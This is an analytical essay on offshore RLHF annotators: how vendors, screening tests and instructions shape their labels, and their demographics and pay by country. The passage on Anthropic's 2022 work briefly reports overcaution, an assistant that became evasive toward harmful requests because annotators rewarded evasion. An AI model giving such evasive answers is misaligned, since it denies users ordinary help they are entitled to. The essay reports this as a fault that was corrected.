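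Jane Mansbridge, in a 1999 article on whether Black people should represent Black people and women represent women, gave a conditional yes. She thought shared experience was especially useful when a group's interests are still unformed, because a representative can then draw on what she has lived through. She also warned against assuming that a group has an essence all its members share. She distinguished an assembly that reproduces the whole population in miniature, as one chosen by lot might, from one that deliberately includes members of particular groups. A developer that hires Kenyans to add a Kenyan view is doing something like the second, and the vendor decides which Kenyans. Unlike a large random draw, the vendor's recruitment gives the developer no reason to expect their views to be distributed like the country's.

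This hardly matters for some labels. Kenyans who follow politics are likely to know what "madoadoa" can mean, and a graduate can explain it as well as a street trader. Nationality does much less to qualify someone to answer the question about the sick father, because age, money and schooling could all affect the answer. A useful test is whether the label would change if different people from the same country had passed the filters.

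### Every pool has filters

Defenders of offshoring can fairly object that American crowdworkers are also a narrow group. Like workers in Kenya or the Philippines, they need English, a computer, spare time and a willingness to accept the pay, and over 70 per cent of those Anthropic used had degrees. If every available pool is narrow, drawing on four nationalities seems at least as good as drawing on one.

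This is a good reason not to go back to hiring only Americans, but it doesn't show that the filters do equal damage everywhere. The same advertisement can recruit Americans who are fairly typical of their country and Kenyans who are very unusual in theirs. Nearly every adult in Ohio speaks fluent English and most have a computer, so those requirements exclude few people there. In the invented country, the English requirement alone excluded 74 per cent.

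A mix of nationalities also makes the filters harder to see. A developer with 20 American graduates would almost certainly notice that its pool is narrow, but one with five graduates from each of four countries may call its pool diverse and not check what else the annotators share. The number of countries can also mislead, because nationalities may be spread unevenly across tasks. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of human comparisons, drew annotators from at least 40 countries. Indians made up 19.9 per cent of the annotators who judged code but only 2.8 per cent of those who judged general requests, where values are more likely to matter. Filipinos made up 3.2 per cent of the general group, and Kenyans appeared only in the group working on languages other than English.

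Vendors can loosen the filters. J-PAL's *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya* describes a randomised trial, begun in 2017, with 1,115 low-income applicants to Sama's training programme in Nairobi. Applicants needed English and a high-school certificate but no degree. Average pay at Sama's centre was 2.5 times the formal minimum wage. The trial was limited to people aged 18 to 35, and those Sama hired did work such as tagging images, which calls for little moral judgment. But they were not the graduates whom platforms prefer. A table of annotators' countries would list both a Sama trainee from a poor part of Nairobi and a freelancer with a master's degree under Kenya.

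## The case that annotators apply the developer's values, not their own

People who think offshoring broadens the values in training and people who think it skews them both assume that an annotator's own values affect which answer she picks. Others doubt this. In their view, the developer decides what counts as a good answer and annotators recognise it, much as an examiner marking history essays follows a mark scheme. If the examiner does this well, her opinion of Napoleon makes no difference to the grade.

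Suppose that in the example of the sick father, the developer had written a rule that the chatbot should never press family duty on a user. The annotator in Nairobi might still think answer B gives the better advice, but she would mark A, and so would annotators in Manila and Ohio. Offshoring would then neither broaden nor skew the values in the data, which would be those of the few people who wrote the rule. They are probably a narrower group than any annotator pool, so anyone who wants a wide range of judgment in AI would still have reason to worry.

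The view depends on developers wanting annotators to apply the developer's values rather than their own, and on annotators doing so. Developers' papers are good evidence of what developers want, but finding out what annotators do requires watching them, or at least asking them.

### Three jobs an annotator might have

Coyne distinguishes three roles a developer might give annotators. In the first, which he calls extension, annotators extend the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time to consider. If the designers think an annotator chose wrongly, they have no reason to let her choice stand.

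An annotator may instead give the designers evidence they didn't have, either about a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, or about what some community thinks. If they disagree with her choice, they have a reason to reconsider.

Finally, annotators may have authority, meaning that designers should follow their decision even if they disagree with it. Coyne thinks annotators could have this authority only as a random or representative group, a "mini-legislature" of sorts, and probably only if the developer agreed to it. A vendor's pool, shaped by English tests and low pay, doesn't qualify.

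Each role calls for a different way of organising the work. The table adapts Coyne's recommendations.

| Role | Whom to hire | What to ask | How to check the labels | How to combine votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Against the designers' own labels, or by agreement among annotators | One verdict is usually enough |
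| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Given what you know, is this true? | By agreement among annotators | One verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative group, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Not by agreement, since people really do differ | Keep the proportions |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to produce this? | Not by agreement | Whatever is fair, perhaps majority rule |

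Coyne calls concerns about the diversity of the annotator pool "misplaced" if annotators are there to extend the designers' judgments. A developer that wants to know what its team in San Francisco would have chosen gains nothing from an annotator who disagrees with that team, because any disagreement counts as a mistake. Coyne would expect such a developer to favour annotators demographically similar to its designers. Hiring in Nairobi would then make sense mainly to save money, with detailed instructions and strict checking to make up for the differences between annotators and designers.

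An annotator's background still matters when the developer's own standard refers to other people's views. If a developer wants its chatbot to refuse whatever Kenyans would recognise as hate speech, an annotator who knows what "madoadoa" can mean is more useful to it than one who shares its researchers' opinions. She is still carrying out the developer's wishes, but the developer needs her knowledge to apply its standard.

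### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2022

Two early RLHF projects gave annotators very different roles. One was OpenAI's InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) lists four influences on the model. The first is the annotators' preferences. The second is the researchers' own, since "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". The others are the customers whose prompts OpenAI used and the narrow circle from which those customers came. Coyne reasonably takes the quoted sentence as a statement of the extension model. But because the list also includes annotators' preferences, OpenAI's position was therefore that these did count, after its researchers had shaped them.

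The shaping started with agreement screening, which means hiring or keeping annotators according to how often they agree with the developer or with one another. Applicants flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and the researchers measured how often these judgements matched their own. The researchers also scored applicants' written replies to delicate prompts out of seven. The soft cut-offs were 75 per cent agreement on both flagging and ranking, and six out of seven for the writing.

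OpenAI also asked applicants which topics or cultural groups they could identify sensitive speech for. It wanted a team that could collectively recognise speech offensive to many kinds of people, but for legal reasons it couldn't hire by demographic group. This is hard to reconcile with the view that annotators only extend the researchers' judgement, because it treats annotators as knowing things the researchers don't. Coyne considers this a minor inconsistency, but the researchers' own standard may have been to take other people's standards into account.

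Once hired, annotators worked from written instructions and asked the researchers about difficult cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user first while it was collecting training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. An annotator who followed both instructions would rank a useful answer to a dangerous request high when labeling training data and low in the evaluations, even if her own views hadn't changed. This is good evidence that a developer can override annotators' priorities when its instructions address them. Ouyang and colleagues didn't measure how much the instructions changed the labels, but they called for research on it.

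Anthropic took almost the opposite approach in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), letting annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". Annotators chatted with a model that offered two answers at each turn. Those asking for help chose the more helpful and honest answer, while those trying to provoke bad behaviour chose the more harmful one. The researchers decided which annotators to keep mainly by how sophisticated and varied the annotators' messages were, because they suspected that people who write well also judge well. They did not filter by agreement, and hoped that the diversity of the data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for this.

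When they checked afterwards, the researchers agreed with the annotators only about 63 per cent of the time, and tossing a coin would have produced 50. These annotators were clearly not reproducing the researchers' standard. But they needn't have had different values, since carelessness also lowers agreement. Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the annotators did. A model trained on many people's choices tends to smooth out individual lapses, so some of the disagreement was probably noise. (The comparison used only about 320 examples, which the researchers suspected were unusually poor ones.)

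There is better evidence that the annotators' own interpretation of "harmless" affected the assistant's behavior. *Constitutional AI*, a later Anthropic paper, reports that the company's assistant had become evasive because annotators rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. Anthropic regarded this as a fault and tried to correct it, partly by replacing human judgments of harm with AI feedback. By then, other developers were also using the earlier data. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) reports that more than 200 models have been trained on it.

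Neither project shows what offshore annotators do when a developer leaves the interpretation to them. In Anthropic's project, Bai and colleagues gave this freedom to annotators in the United States. They also tried an international group from the same platform and found its data quality "considerably lower", but they relied on spot-checks and didn't study the difference systematically. OpenAI's annotators came mostly from the United States and South-East Asia, but it screened them for agreement with its own researchers.

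### Following the client in India and Latin America

Interviews with offshore annotators suggest that most have little freedom to apply their own values. For *Whose AI Dream?*, Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022) interviewed 25 annotators in India, 10 people who managed annotation in countries including Kenya and the Philippines, and 12 engineers and researchers who used the results, between December 2020 and July 2021. The Indian annotators mostly worked full-time for annotation companies, which had roughly one quality analyst for every four or five annotators. These analysts checked every label, a senior analyst then checked a sample, and a project manager checked again before delivery. By then accuracy, defined as doing what the client wanted, was usually about 98 per cent.

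Clients could also change their requirements. One client rejected a set of street images because the annotators hadn't separated dry grass from gravel, although the original guideline hadn't asked them to. One annotator objected that the two look alike in some seasons, and that the distinction was pointless behind a fence, where the car would never go. His objection was dismissed as laziness. Only one of the 25 described a suggestion that a client had adopted, which was to add a magnifying-glass icon to the software.

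This shows tight control, but over tasks where annotators' values would have made little difference. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that most of the people they interviewed labelled images for self-driving cars. Annotators who accept a client's judgment about what counts as gravel may be less willing to accept it about what counts as blasphemy.

Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, studied work that came closer to moral judgment, including identifying racism, hate speech and sexual content. Between 2019 and 2021 they collected 210 instruction documents and conducted 55 interviews: 41 with annotators, six with managers and eight with people at the companies that commissioned the work. The annotators worked either on three online platforms in Venezuela or in the Buenos Aires office of an annotation company that hires from poor neighbourhoods.

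Miceli and Posada concluded that clients used instructions to impose their own interpretation of the data, often an American one, rather than to draw on the wisdom of crowds. In a task about racist images, a client told annotators not to count a kind of content that the researchers considered plainly antisemitic. A machine-learning engineer in Germany told the researchers, "Noise is what doesn't fit your guidelines." The Buenos Aires company held meetings before new projects to check that everyone on the team was thinking the same way. One Venezuelan platform put recruits through an unpaid week-long "boot camp", where a trainer told them to think like a machine.

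A Venezuelan annotator identified as Gonzalo had to label hateful posts. He said the guideline's examples were easy, but the real posts were harder and he had to interpret the context himself, knowing the client would mark him wrong if it disagreed. He thought the client wouldn't regard the sentence "kick the latinos out" as hateful, though a Latino would read it differently. Standpoint theory predicts this sort of difference, and the case for offshoring depends on it. But if Gonzalo labels the sentence as he expects the client to, the developer gets the same label it would have got from an American. If he follows his own reading, the client may reject the label, in which case his perspective still adds nothing to the data.

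Even annotators who could choose their own categories tried to anticipate what the client wanted. On one project, the Buenos Aires team had to invent labels for vehicles in "neutral" Spanish, free of Argentine idiom, and they discussed at length which words the client would find neutral. Some of this deference comes from fear of losing the work, but several annotators also said the client's interpretation made the most sense because the client knew what the system was for.

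The Venezuelan interviews may overstate how much annotators defer. Miceli and Posada found interviewees through online groups where annotators exchange advice, including advice on how to satisfy clients. No one compared the interviewees' labels with the ones they would have chosen freely, so the interviews are strong evidence that annotators try to follow the client but weaker evidence that they succeed.

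Annotators in these same groups do not always apply the developer's standard directly. Many Venezuelan annotators have limited English, and *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also describes online groups that help members understand what clients want. Some of the annotators Miceli and Posada studied relied on guides that colleagues had written in Spanish, including one for a hate-speech task, so they were applying a colleague's interpretation of the client's rules. If a popular guide gets a rule wrong, everyone who uses it will make the same mistake, and these correlated errors will have nothing to do with the annotators' values.

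### What the rules leave open

Documents that became public in 2025 give some idea of how detailed developers' rules can be. A leaked set of Meta's standards for chatbot behaviour ran to more than 200 pages and applied to staff and contractors, according to a Reuters report that Willison (2025) quotes. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes at least seven Google instruction manuals among files that Scale AI had left exposed. Those manuals covered matters such as the chatbot Bard's difficulty with complex questions, which has more to do with competence than values.

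Blum (2025) reports that leaked safety guidelines from the vendor Surge AI, last updated in July 2024, told annotators to mark claims about AI taking over the world as "Unrelated to Safety". Annotators had to use this label whether or not they worried about an AI takeover themselves. But Futurism notes that the guidelines still left annotators responsible for difficult decisions on subjects such as hate speech and medical advice.

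A longer rulebook doesn't necessarily solve this problem, because annotators still have to interpret the rules. In the instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluations, OpenAI explained "harmless" partly as treating people "with kindness, respect and consideration". Annotators who have never met the researchers have to use their own idea of respect, and people in Manila and Ohio may differ over how much respect a daughter owes her father. OpenAI also gave annotators a page of advice on trade-offs, but still told them to use their best judgment.

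Rules that settle most cases can still leave annotators considerable influence. In the earlier example, 70 per cent of graduates and 40 per cent of everyone else preferred the answer about the daughter's career. Suppose the developer's rules settle four fifths of comparisons about family life, and this gap remains in the other fifth. Replacing a pool of graduates with a pool of non-graduates would then change the overall result by only six points. But a reward model can learn to score different kinds of request differently. On the kinds of request the rules don't cover, where the developer has given the model no other guidance, the change would be the full 30 points. A developer that looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that it hardly mattered whom it hired.

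Annotators may also not know whether the developer wants their opinion. Coyne argues that when instructions don't make this clear, some annotators will guess at company policy, others will consult their own conscience, and others will think about what the public would accept. The developer then puts these responses into one dataset, although they answer different questions. One client whose instructions Miceli and Posada collected told annotators that it valued their "individual opinion", then warned that it would ban anyone who gave "low quality responses" and refuse to pay them. That warning gave annotators a reason to withhold unusual opinions.

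The third view is therefore more convincing for some tasks than others. Coyne thinks extension suits questions of style, such as whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, because the company is entitled to choose. But he thinks questions about offensiveness need evidence of what a community believes, which a company can't supply by writing a rule.

### Who passes an agreement test

Developers can try to close the remaining gaps by hiring people who already think as they do. Screening applicants for agreement with the developer's judgments favors such people, even if the developer only means to test for care and competence.

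Suppose a screening test has 20 items and a pass mark of 15. Fifteen items have a clear answer, and every applicant agrees with the researchers on these 90 per cent of the time. The other five depend on values. Half the applicants broadly share the researchers' outlook and agree with them on 80 per cent of these items, while the other half agree on 20 per cent. About 97 per cent of the like-minded applicants will pass, but only 51 per cent of the others will, though they are just as careful. As a result, about 65 per cent of those hired will share the researchers' outlook, up from half of the applicants.

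The annotators in this example apply their own values, and the labels will end up closer to the developer's values because it has hired people whose values resemble its own. Agreement screening is therefore another selection filter, and a more direct one than a degree or a fast internet connection, because it selects people by their judgments. A developer that used the same test in Kenya, the Philippines, India and Venezuela would hire the people in each country whose outlook was closest to that of its own researchers. This fits the claim of a new skew better than the third view, that annotators' values don't matter.

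The difference between a screening test and a written rule matters on questions the test left out. A woman in Manila who agrees with the researchers about slurs and sexual content may still believe that a daughter should stay with her sick father rather than leave for a career. A written rule about family duty would lead her to mark the answer that favors the career, but passing a test that didn't cover families would not.

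OpenAI's data provide a partial check on how much screening matters. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of annotators from the same vendors without giving them the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of its predecessor, GPT-3, about as often as the screened annotators did. Its members also agreed with one another slightly more often (77 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent). If screening had produced an unusually like-minded group, one would expect the screened annotators to agree more often.

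This is a reason to doubt that the screening test made much difference on everyday requests, but it is weak evidence about moral ones. Only about 1 per cent of the prompts used to train the reward model asked for a moral judgment, and InstructGPT was so much better than GPT-3 at following instructions that people with very different values could easily prefer it. The unscreened annotators also came through the same vendors, so they had already passed most of the other filters. A better experiment would give screened and unscreened annotators from one country the same moral questions, first with the developer's rules and then without them. If the two groups differed only without the rules, that would support the third view, that annotators apply the developer's values instead of their own.

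## Who the offshore annotators are

The argument that offshoring creates a new skew depends on offshore annotators being English-speaking, young, urban, educated and short of money. Each of these claims could be wrong independently of the others, and its accuracy might vary by country.

Finding out who offshore annotators are is difficult because nobody has a list of them to sample from. Researchers have surveyed the people they could reach, and how they reached them affects what they found.

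### How researchers found them

One way to survey annotators is to post a questionnaire as a paid task on a platform they use. Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025), in *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America*, surveyed 214 people in Venezuela and 220 in Argentina in Spanish in 2021 and 2022, and 477 in Brazil in Portuguese in January 2023. They recruited mainly through Microworkers, which offers AI training tasks alongside jobs such as "liking" a client's social media posts. Raymond, Neveux and colleagues (2025), in *Data Work in Egypt*, recruited through Microworkers and a similar platform, Clickworker, and received 639 complete responses in Arabic between May and September 2024. The Egyptian data can help check whether a pattern holds outside the countries usually discussed in this debate.

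Posch, Bleier and colleagues (2018) reported a larger but now rather old survey in *Characterizing the Global Crowd Workforce*. They posted an English questionnaire on the platform CrowdFlower in ten countries, including Venezuela, India and the Philippines, in late 2016 and again in mid-2017. They discarded about a third of the responses for failed attention checks, which left 11,946.

Tubaro and colleagues warn that "notions of statistical representativeness hardly apply" to such samples, because nobody knows how many people use these platforms or who they are. A random sample of 214 would give percentages accurate to within about six or seven points, but this one wasn't random, so the error could be much larger. The platforms' own records may also be unreliable, since some Venezuelans told the researchers that they hide their location to pass as residents of neighbouring countries, where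 workers get better-paid tasks.

In Kenya, researchers recruited respondents through workers' organisations. For *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026), Wilson, Mair and colleagues circulated ten questions in December 2025 on a messaging channel run by a data workers' collective, and 134 people replied without pay. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) gives preliminary results from a survey of 57 people, conducted with Kenya's Data Labelers Association. People who join such groups may have more grievances than those who don't. WageIndicator's respondents also answered just after Meta had ended its contract with Sama, when more than 1,000 people in Kenya were losing their jobs.

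The Philippine evidence has the opposite weakness. *Profiling Platform Workers in the Philippines* (Jandoc, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) used the 2025 Jobs and Skills Survey, which is nationally representative and allows a proper comparison with other workers. But it counted anyone who had done paid work through an online platform in the previous two years, including drivers and couriers, and annotators are probably a small part of that group. Fairwork did survey annotators, 129 of the roughly 1,400 data workers at Appen's centre in Imus, between November 2024 and February 2025, but it didn't try to make the sample representative even of that office.

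For India, the recent evidence comes mostly from journalists and from the companies they visited.

### Young, though less so in the Philippines

Tubaro and colleagues found that 68 per cent of the people they surveyed in Venezuela were aged 18 to 34, as were 71 per cent in both Argentina and Brazil. In all three countries, people of that age make up fewer than half of all adults. Raymond and colleagues found that the figure was 74 per cent in Egypt.

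WageIndicator's Kenyan respondents were about 27 on average, and most of Wilson and colleagues' respondents were between 20 and 40. These ages are less unusual in Kenya than in Italy or Japan. Half of all Kenyans are younger than about 20, and people in their twenties and thirties make up most of the adult population. But a pool of Kenyans in their twenties includes no one who remembers the country before multi-party elections returned in 1992, which could matter for questions about politics.

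Among Filipino platform workers, 6 per cent are 55 or over, compared with 13 per cent of all workers. People under 25 are also slightly underrepresented, at 11 per cent compared with 13 per cent. Jandoc and colleagues put the average age of people who use platforms every day at 36, and of people who have never used one at 41. Annotators may be younger than platform workers as a whole, since the wider group includes drivers, and Posch and colleagues found that most CrowdFlower workers were aged 18 to 34 in every country they studied.

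### Graduates, but not always from graduate families

The evidence is most consistent on education. In the Philippines, 70 per cent of platform workers have some higher education, compared with 32 per cent of the workforce. Most of WageIndicator's Kenyan respondents had a bachelor's degree, which only a small minority of Kenyan adults have. Joan Kinyua, president of the Data Labelers Association, said of its members in an AI Now Institute interview, "We all have university degrees." This is a campaigner's generalisation, and the Sama trainees in the J-PAL trial didn't need a degree. In Egypt, Raymond and colleagues report that 70 per cent have at least a bachelor's degree, though their count of 496 out of 671 is 74 per cent.

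The Philippine figures allow an estimate of how much this skew could matter. If 70 per cent of graduates and 40 per cent of everyone else chose the answer about the daughter's career, as in the example of the sick father, and everyone with higher education counted as a graduate, about 61 per cent of Filipino platform workers would choose that answer, compared with 49 per cent of the workforce. This 12-point gap is large enough to change which answer wins, but it is less than half the 27-point gap in the earlier example, where the whole pool had degrees. The gap for Filipino annotators could be larger or smaller, since they may be more or less educated than platform workers in general.

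Studies disagree about how educated Venezuelan annotators are. Tubaro and colleagues found that 63 per cent of their Venezuelan respondents had a university degree, often in engineering or computing, and only 15 per cent had stopped at secondary school or earlier. Posch and colleagues had found Venezuelans less educated than crowdworkers in the low-income countries they studied. Indians were more than twice as likely as Venezuelans to have a bachelor's degree and more than three times as likely to have a master's. Fewer than half of the Venezuelans can therefore have had either degree, because the Indian shares can't add up to more than 100 per cent.

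An English questionnaire should have favoured educated Venezuelans, so language doesn't explain the difference. The earlier group was very young and included many students, some of whom may have been working towards a degree. Venezuela's economic collapse may also have pushed more professionals onto platforms between the two surveys. However, the share who had only finished high school rose in the eight months between Posch and colleagues' two rounds. The education level of a Venezuelan pool could therefore vary a good deal by platform and year.

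Annotators in Brazil and Argentina have more mixed levels of education. In Brazil, 43 per cent of respondents had a degree and 44 per cent had no more than secondary schooling. In Argentina, the figures were 41 and 31 per cent. Tubaro and colleagues say that even Argentina's share of graduates is well above the average for its workforce, so these pools are still skewed towards educated people. But a developer that hired through the same platform in Brazil would get many people without degrees.

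Annotators with the same level of education can also come from different social classes. *Rural India powers global AI models* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP published in The Star, profiles Amala Dhanapal, an annotator in Tamil Nadu who is the first graduate in her family. Her father is a tailor and her mother is a housewife. A table of annotators' education would group her with a surgeon's daughter from Mumbai, though the two may have very different ideas about money, marriage and what a daughter owes her parents.

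### The villages and small towns of India

In the Philippines, 74 per cent of platform workers live in urban areas, compared with 58 per cent of the workforce. Metropolitan Manila has 31 per cent of the country's platform workers but 15 per cent of all its workers. Slightly over half of the Brazilians whom Tubaro and colleagues surveyed lived in large cities such as São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro. Egyptian respondents were concentrated in Cairo and Alexandria, though some came from every part of the country. Nearly nine in ten Venezuelans live in towns or cities, so an urban pool there would hardly be a skew.

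India is the main counterexample. AFP met Chandmani Kerketta, a 27-year-old from one of India's officially recognised tribal communities. She labels data on a night shift from her home in Jharkhand, sleeps a little, then helps on her family's farm. AFP estimates that at least 200,000 annotators work in India's villages and small towns, roughly half of the world's data-labelling workforce.

That number is an estimate by Scry AI, an American company, and it doesn't fit well with other figures. A 2025 report by Nasscom, the Indian software industry's trade body, estimated that all of India has about 70,000 annotators, including part-timers. Mohan cites this estimate in *AI data jobs attract highly skilled Indians*, a Straits Times article that the annotation company iMerit has republished. The two organisations may be counting different kinds of work. Scry AI's estimate also implies a world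 total of 400,000, which looks low given that Appen alone claims a remote crowd of over a million, although many people who register with a platform may do little work there.

The claim that much of the work happens outside the biggest cities is more credible than either total. Mohan reports that 80 per cent of Indian annotation takes place in "non-metropolitan" cities. But one of the examples is Jaipur, which has over three million people, so the term includes large cities. Another is Salem, where the company NextWealth has an office. The founders of iMerit and NextWealth told Mohan that they set out to employ small-town graduates, who cost less than big-city graduates and are less likely to leave.

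The Indian case weakens the description of annotators as urban, but not as young or educated. Kerketta has a history degree and was the first in her family to go to college. A colleague of Dhanapal's has a master's in mathematics. Most of iMerit's 5,000 employees, a few of whom work in Bhutan and the United States, are graduates, and most are under 35. About two thirds of Indians live in the countryside, so hiring there brings the annotator pool closer to the population in one respect, but the villagers hired are far more educated than their neighbours.

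Their tasks also limit how much their outlook can affect a model's values. Most of the AFP examples involve labelling road markings, headlights and animals for driverless cars. But one annotator mentioned deciding from video whether someone at a cash machine was probably a burglar or a customer. That requires an opinion about what looks suspicious, which might well differ between a village in Jharkhand and a suburb of Dallas.

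### English is often the researchers' own filter

A survey in English can't measure how many annotators don't speak the language. Posch and colleagues acknowledge that their questionnaire reached only people with enough English to answer it, though they argue that most CrowdFlower tasks also required English. Tubaro and colleagues reached Venezuelans, Argentines and Brazilians in their own languages, and found that they had to cope with English as a second language to work. The Venezuelans relied heavily on automatic translators, which can let someone work on an English-language project without being fluent.

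A degree doesn't guarantee good English. According to Mohan, annotators in India's small towns struggle with the language and with the foreign contexts of their projects. One team spent one to three months learning about branded sneakers before it could help a model spot fakes.

Kenya fits the description better. Kinyua says her members all speak English very well, and both Kenyan surveys appear to have reached people already comfortable working in English. Fairwork offered its questionnaire to Appen's staff in both English and Filipino, which was sensible even in a country known for English-speaking call centres.

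The requirement is probably stricter for the work that most affects a model's values. Someone can outline a lorry after reading translated instructions, but comparing two long English answers about a family quarrel requires recognizing subtle differences in tone. People who make these comparisons in English are therefore likely to fit the label more closely than annotators in general, although work in Tamil or Spanish would select a different group.

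### Men in Caracas, women in São Paulo

The usual description leaves out sex, which varies more between countries than age does. Women were 64 per cent of the Brazilians surveyed by Tubaro and colleagues, but 36 per cent of the Venezuelans and 30 per cent of the Argentines. In Egypt they were 24 per cent. Wilson and colleagues heard from 57 women (43 per cent) and 77 men in Kenya.

In Brazil, almost two thirds of the women had children in their care, compared with fewer than half of the men. Tubaro and colleagues suggest that women there turned to data work because they could do it at home, often in short spells between other duties. They think the same duties put women at a disadvantage in Venezuela, where far more people depend on the work and compete for it. Many Venezuelans start very early to match their clients' business hours, which is hard for a mother getting children ready for school.

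Jandoc and colleagues found that women make up 56 per cent of Filipino platform workers, compared with 43 per cent of the workforce. Posch and colleagues also found a small female majority among Filipinos on CrowdFlower, and women slightly outnumbered men in Fairwork's sample. The exact national figure is less certain, because Jandoc and colleagues also report that men are 60 per cent of daily users and 44 per cent of occasional ones. Men could then be 44 per cent of all users only if hardly anyone used platforms daily, so Jandoc and colleagues probably calculated the two sets of figures differently.

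A developer that hired on one platform in Brazil and Egypt could therefore end up with Brazilian women and Egyptian men. If the two groups disagreed about family duty, the developer could easily mistake a difference between the sexes for one between the countries.

### How much they earn, and how much they need it

Precarity means depending on poorly paid work that can be withdrawn without notice. An annotator can meet only part of this definition. A student who earns a few dollars towards a concert ticket has insecure, badly paid work but doesn't depend on it. A salaried annotator may depend on every payslip and still have a contract.

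Venezuelans come closest to the full definition. Data work was the main source of income for 75 per cent of those Tubaro and colleagues surveyed, and 68 per cent spent the money on necessities. They earned an average of about $70 a month from it, roughly half the average Venezuelan wage of $138. The work was still worth doing because it paid in dollars while prices in bolívars were at least tripling each year. Dependence can grow quickly. The share of Venezuelans who relied mainly on CrowdFlower rose from 29 to 41.5 per cent in the eight months between Posch and colleagues' two rounds.

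Argentina had high inflation too, but only 31 per cent of annotators there lived mainly on data work. The most common use of the money was saving, at 55 per cent. Many had other jobs and wanted dollars because the peso was losing value. They earned an average of $83 a month from data work, compared with $614 for a registered employee. Tubaro and colleagues describe these annotators as among the better-off in society, so "precarious" describes their work more accurately than their economic position.

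In Brazil, 34 per cent of respondents depended mainly on data work, but the respondents were poorer than their compatriots, with an average household income from all sources of $359 a month, compared with $524 for the general population. They were a disadvantaged group in a fairly stable economy, whereas almost everyone in Venezuela was struggling financially.

Three in four Egyptian respondents said they depended on platforms to earn enough to pay their bills. Nearly half had another job, though, and average platform earnings were about $59 a month, or about 40% of the $147 minimum wage. Someone can need a small top-up to pay the rent without living mainly on it, so the Egyptian percentage is similar to the Venezuelan one but measures something different.

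Pay in Kenya is higher in dollars but still low. The most common monthly range in Wilson and colleagues' survey was $200 to $300, which 42 of the 134 respondents chose, compared with a national average of $540. About half worked between 40 and 60 hours a week. WageIndicator's respondents earned around $200 in the previous month from their main platform or employer. Allowing for hours worked, 94 per cent of the women and 72 per cent of the men earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs. But none of the women and only two in ten men earned enough to cover living costs and work expenses such as internet access and electricity. Nine in ten were worried about their future, although the layoffs at Sama would have caused worry even if pay were good.

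Appen's staff in Imus are employees with contracts rather than freelancers. They earn about $278 a month before tax, and their basic daily rate is about 15 per cent above the local minimum wage. Even so, 57 per cent told Fairwork they always or mostly worried about covering their living costs, and only 5 per cent said they never worried.

Similar pay can support a comfortable life elsewhere. The Star's *Where AI is creating jobs for humans*, a New York Times report on the Indian city of Karur, gives entry-level salaries of $210 to $260 a month at the annotation company Objectways and describes them as comfortable for a city of that size. NextWealth's employees earn between $275 and $550, and Mohan reports that only 5 to 10 per cent of staff leave iMerit and NextWealth each year. These accounts rely heavily on employers and on workers whom reporters met through those employers, so they probably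 understate discontent. Still, an annotator living with her parents in Karur is under less financial pressure than one supporting a family in Nairobi on the same salary.

### The few pools that developers have described

The surveys usually don't show which model an annotator worked on. In the survey by Wilson and colleagues, 79 of 134 respondents said they had worked directly for a large technology company. OpenAI was the most common, with 51, followed by Meta with 35 and Google with 24. Since developers mostly hire through vendors, some respondents may have meant that they worked on the company's projects. In either case, their recollections don't show how the companies used their labels.

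A few surveys by developers firmly link annotators to a model. OpenAI surveyed the people it had hired through the freelancing site Upwork and the vendors Scale and Lionbridge to compare summaries for its 2020 project. Stiennon and colleagues report that 21 replied. Of those who gave their nationality, 45 per cent were American and 30 per cent Filipino, with one person each from South Africa, Serbia, Britain, Turkey and India. The percentages imply that 20 people answered the nationality question, so each accounts for five percentage points. About 86 per cent had a degree and 62 per cent were women. A third were 40 or older, making the group noticeably older than most of the platform samples.

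About 40 annotators worked on InstructGPT, and 19 of them replied to a demographic survey. Ouyang and colleagues report that 22 per cent were Filipino, 22 per cent Bangladeshi and 17 per cent American, with seven other nationalities at 5 per cent each. These figures fit 18 answers, with four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of the seven other countries, which included India but not Kenya or Venezuela. With so few answers, each person accounts for more than five percentage points. The true Filipino share of the team would be 65 per cent if the 22 or so who didn't give a nationality were all Filipino, and 10 per cent if none were.

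Chalkidis's figure of 53 per cent for South-East Asia seems to come from the same survey's question about ethnicity, not residence. Ten of the 19 described themselves as Southeast Asian, but the published categories don't include South Asian, so some of the Bangladeshis probably chose the nearest option. Ouyang and colleagues summarise the group as mostly from the United States or South-East Asia, but by nationality only seven of the 18 were American or Filipino.

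Evidence from this small group supports both sides of the argument about offshoring. Its members came from ten countries, with equal numbers from a mainly Muslim country and a mainly Catholic one, but most were under 35 and nearly all had a degree. The group fits the "offshore" label less well on pay, since 17 of the 19 agreed that OpenAI paid them fairly and none disagreed. The survey was anonymous, but it was also voluntary, and people who felt badly treated may have been less likely to answer a survey from the company that hired them.

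Anthropic's 2022 annotators all lived in the United States, so they offer no evidence about offshore workers. One later disclosure, the preference dataset HelpSteer3, lists annotators' countries but not their age, education or income. The only detailed public evidence about offshore people who judged outputs for a major developer's model is therefore a few dozen replies to OpenAI, all from 2022 or earlier.

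### The label, country by country

The table gives the best available figure for each trait. The Philippine row covers all platform workers except in the last column, and shows the figure for the whole workforce in brackets.

| Country | Young | Educated | Urban | English-speaking | Women | Short of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | 68% aged 18–34 | 63% have a degree | No figure; most of the country is urban | Many rely on translators | 36% | 75% live mainly on data work |
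| Kenya | Average age about 27 | Most have a degree | No figure | Yes, according to the workers' association | 43% | Commonly $200–300 a month; national average $540 |
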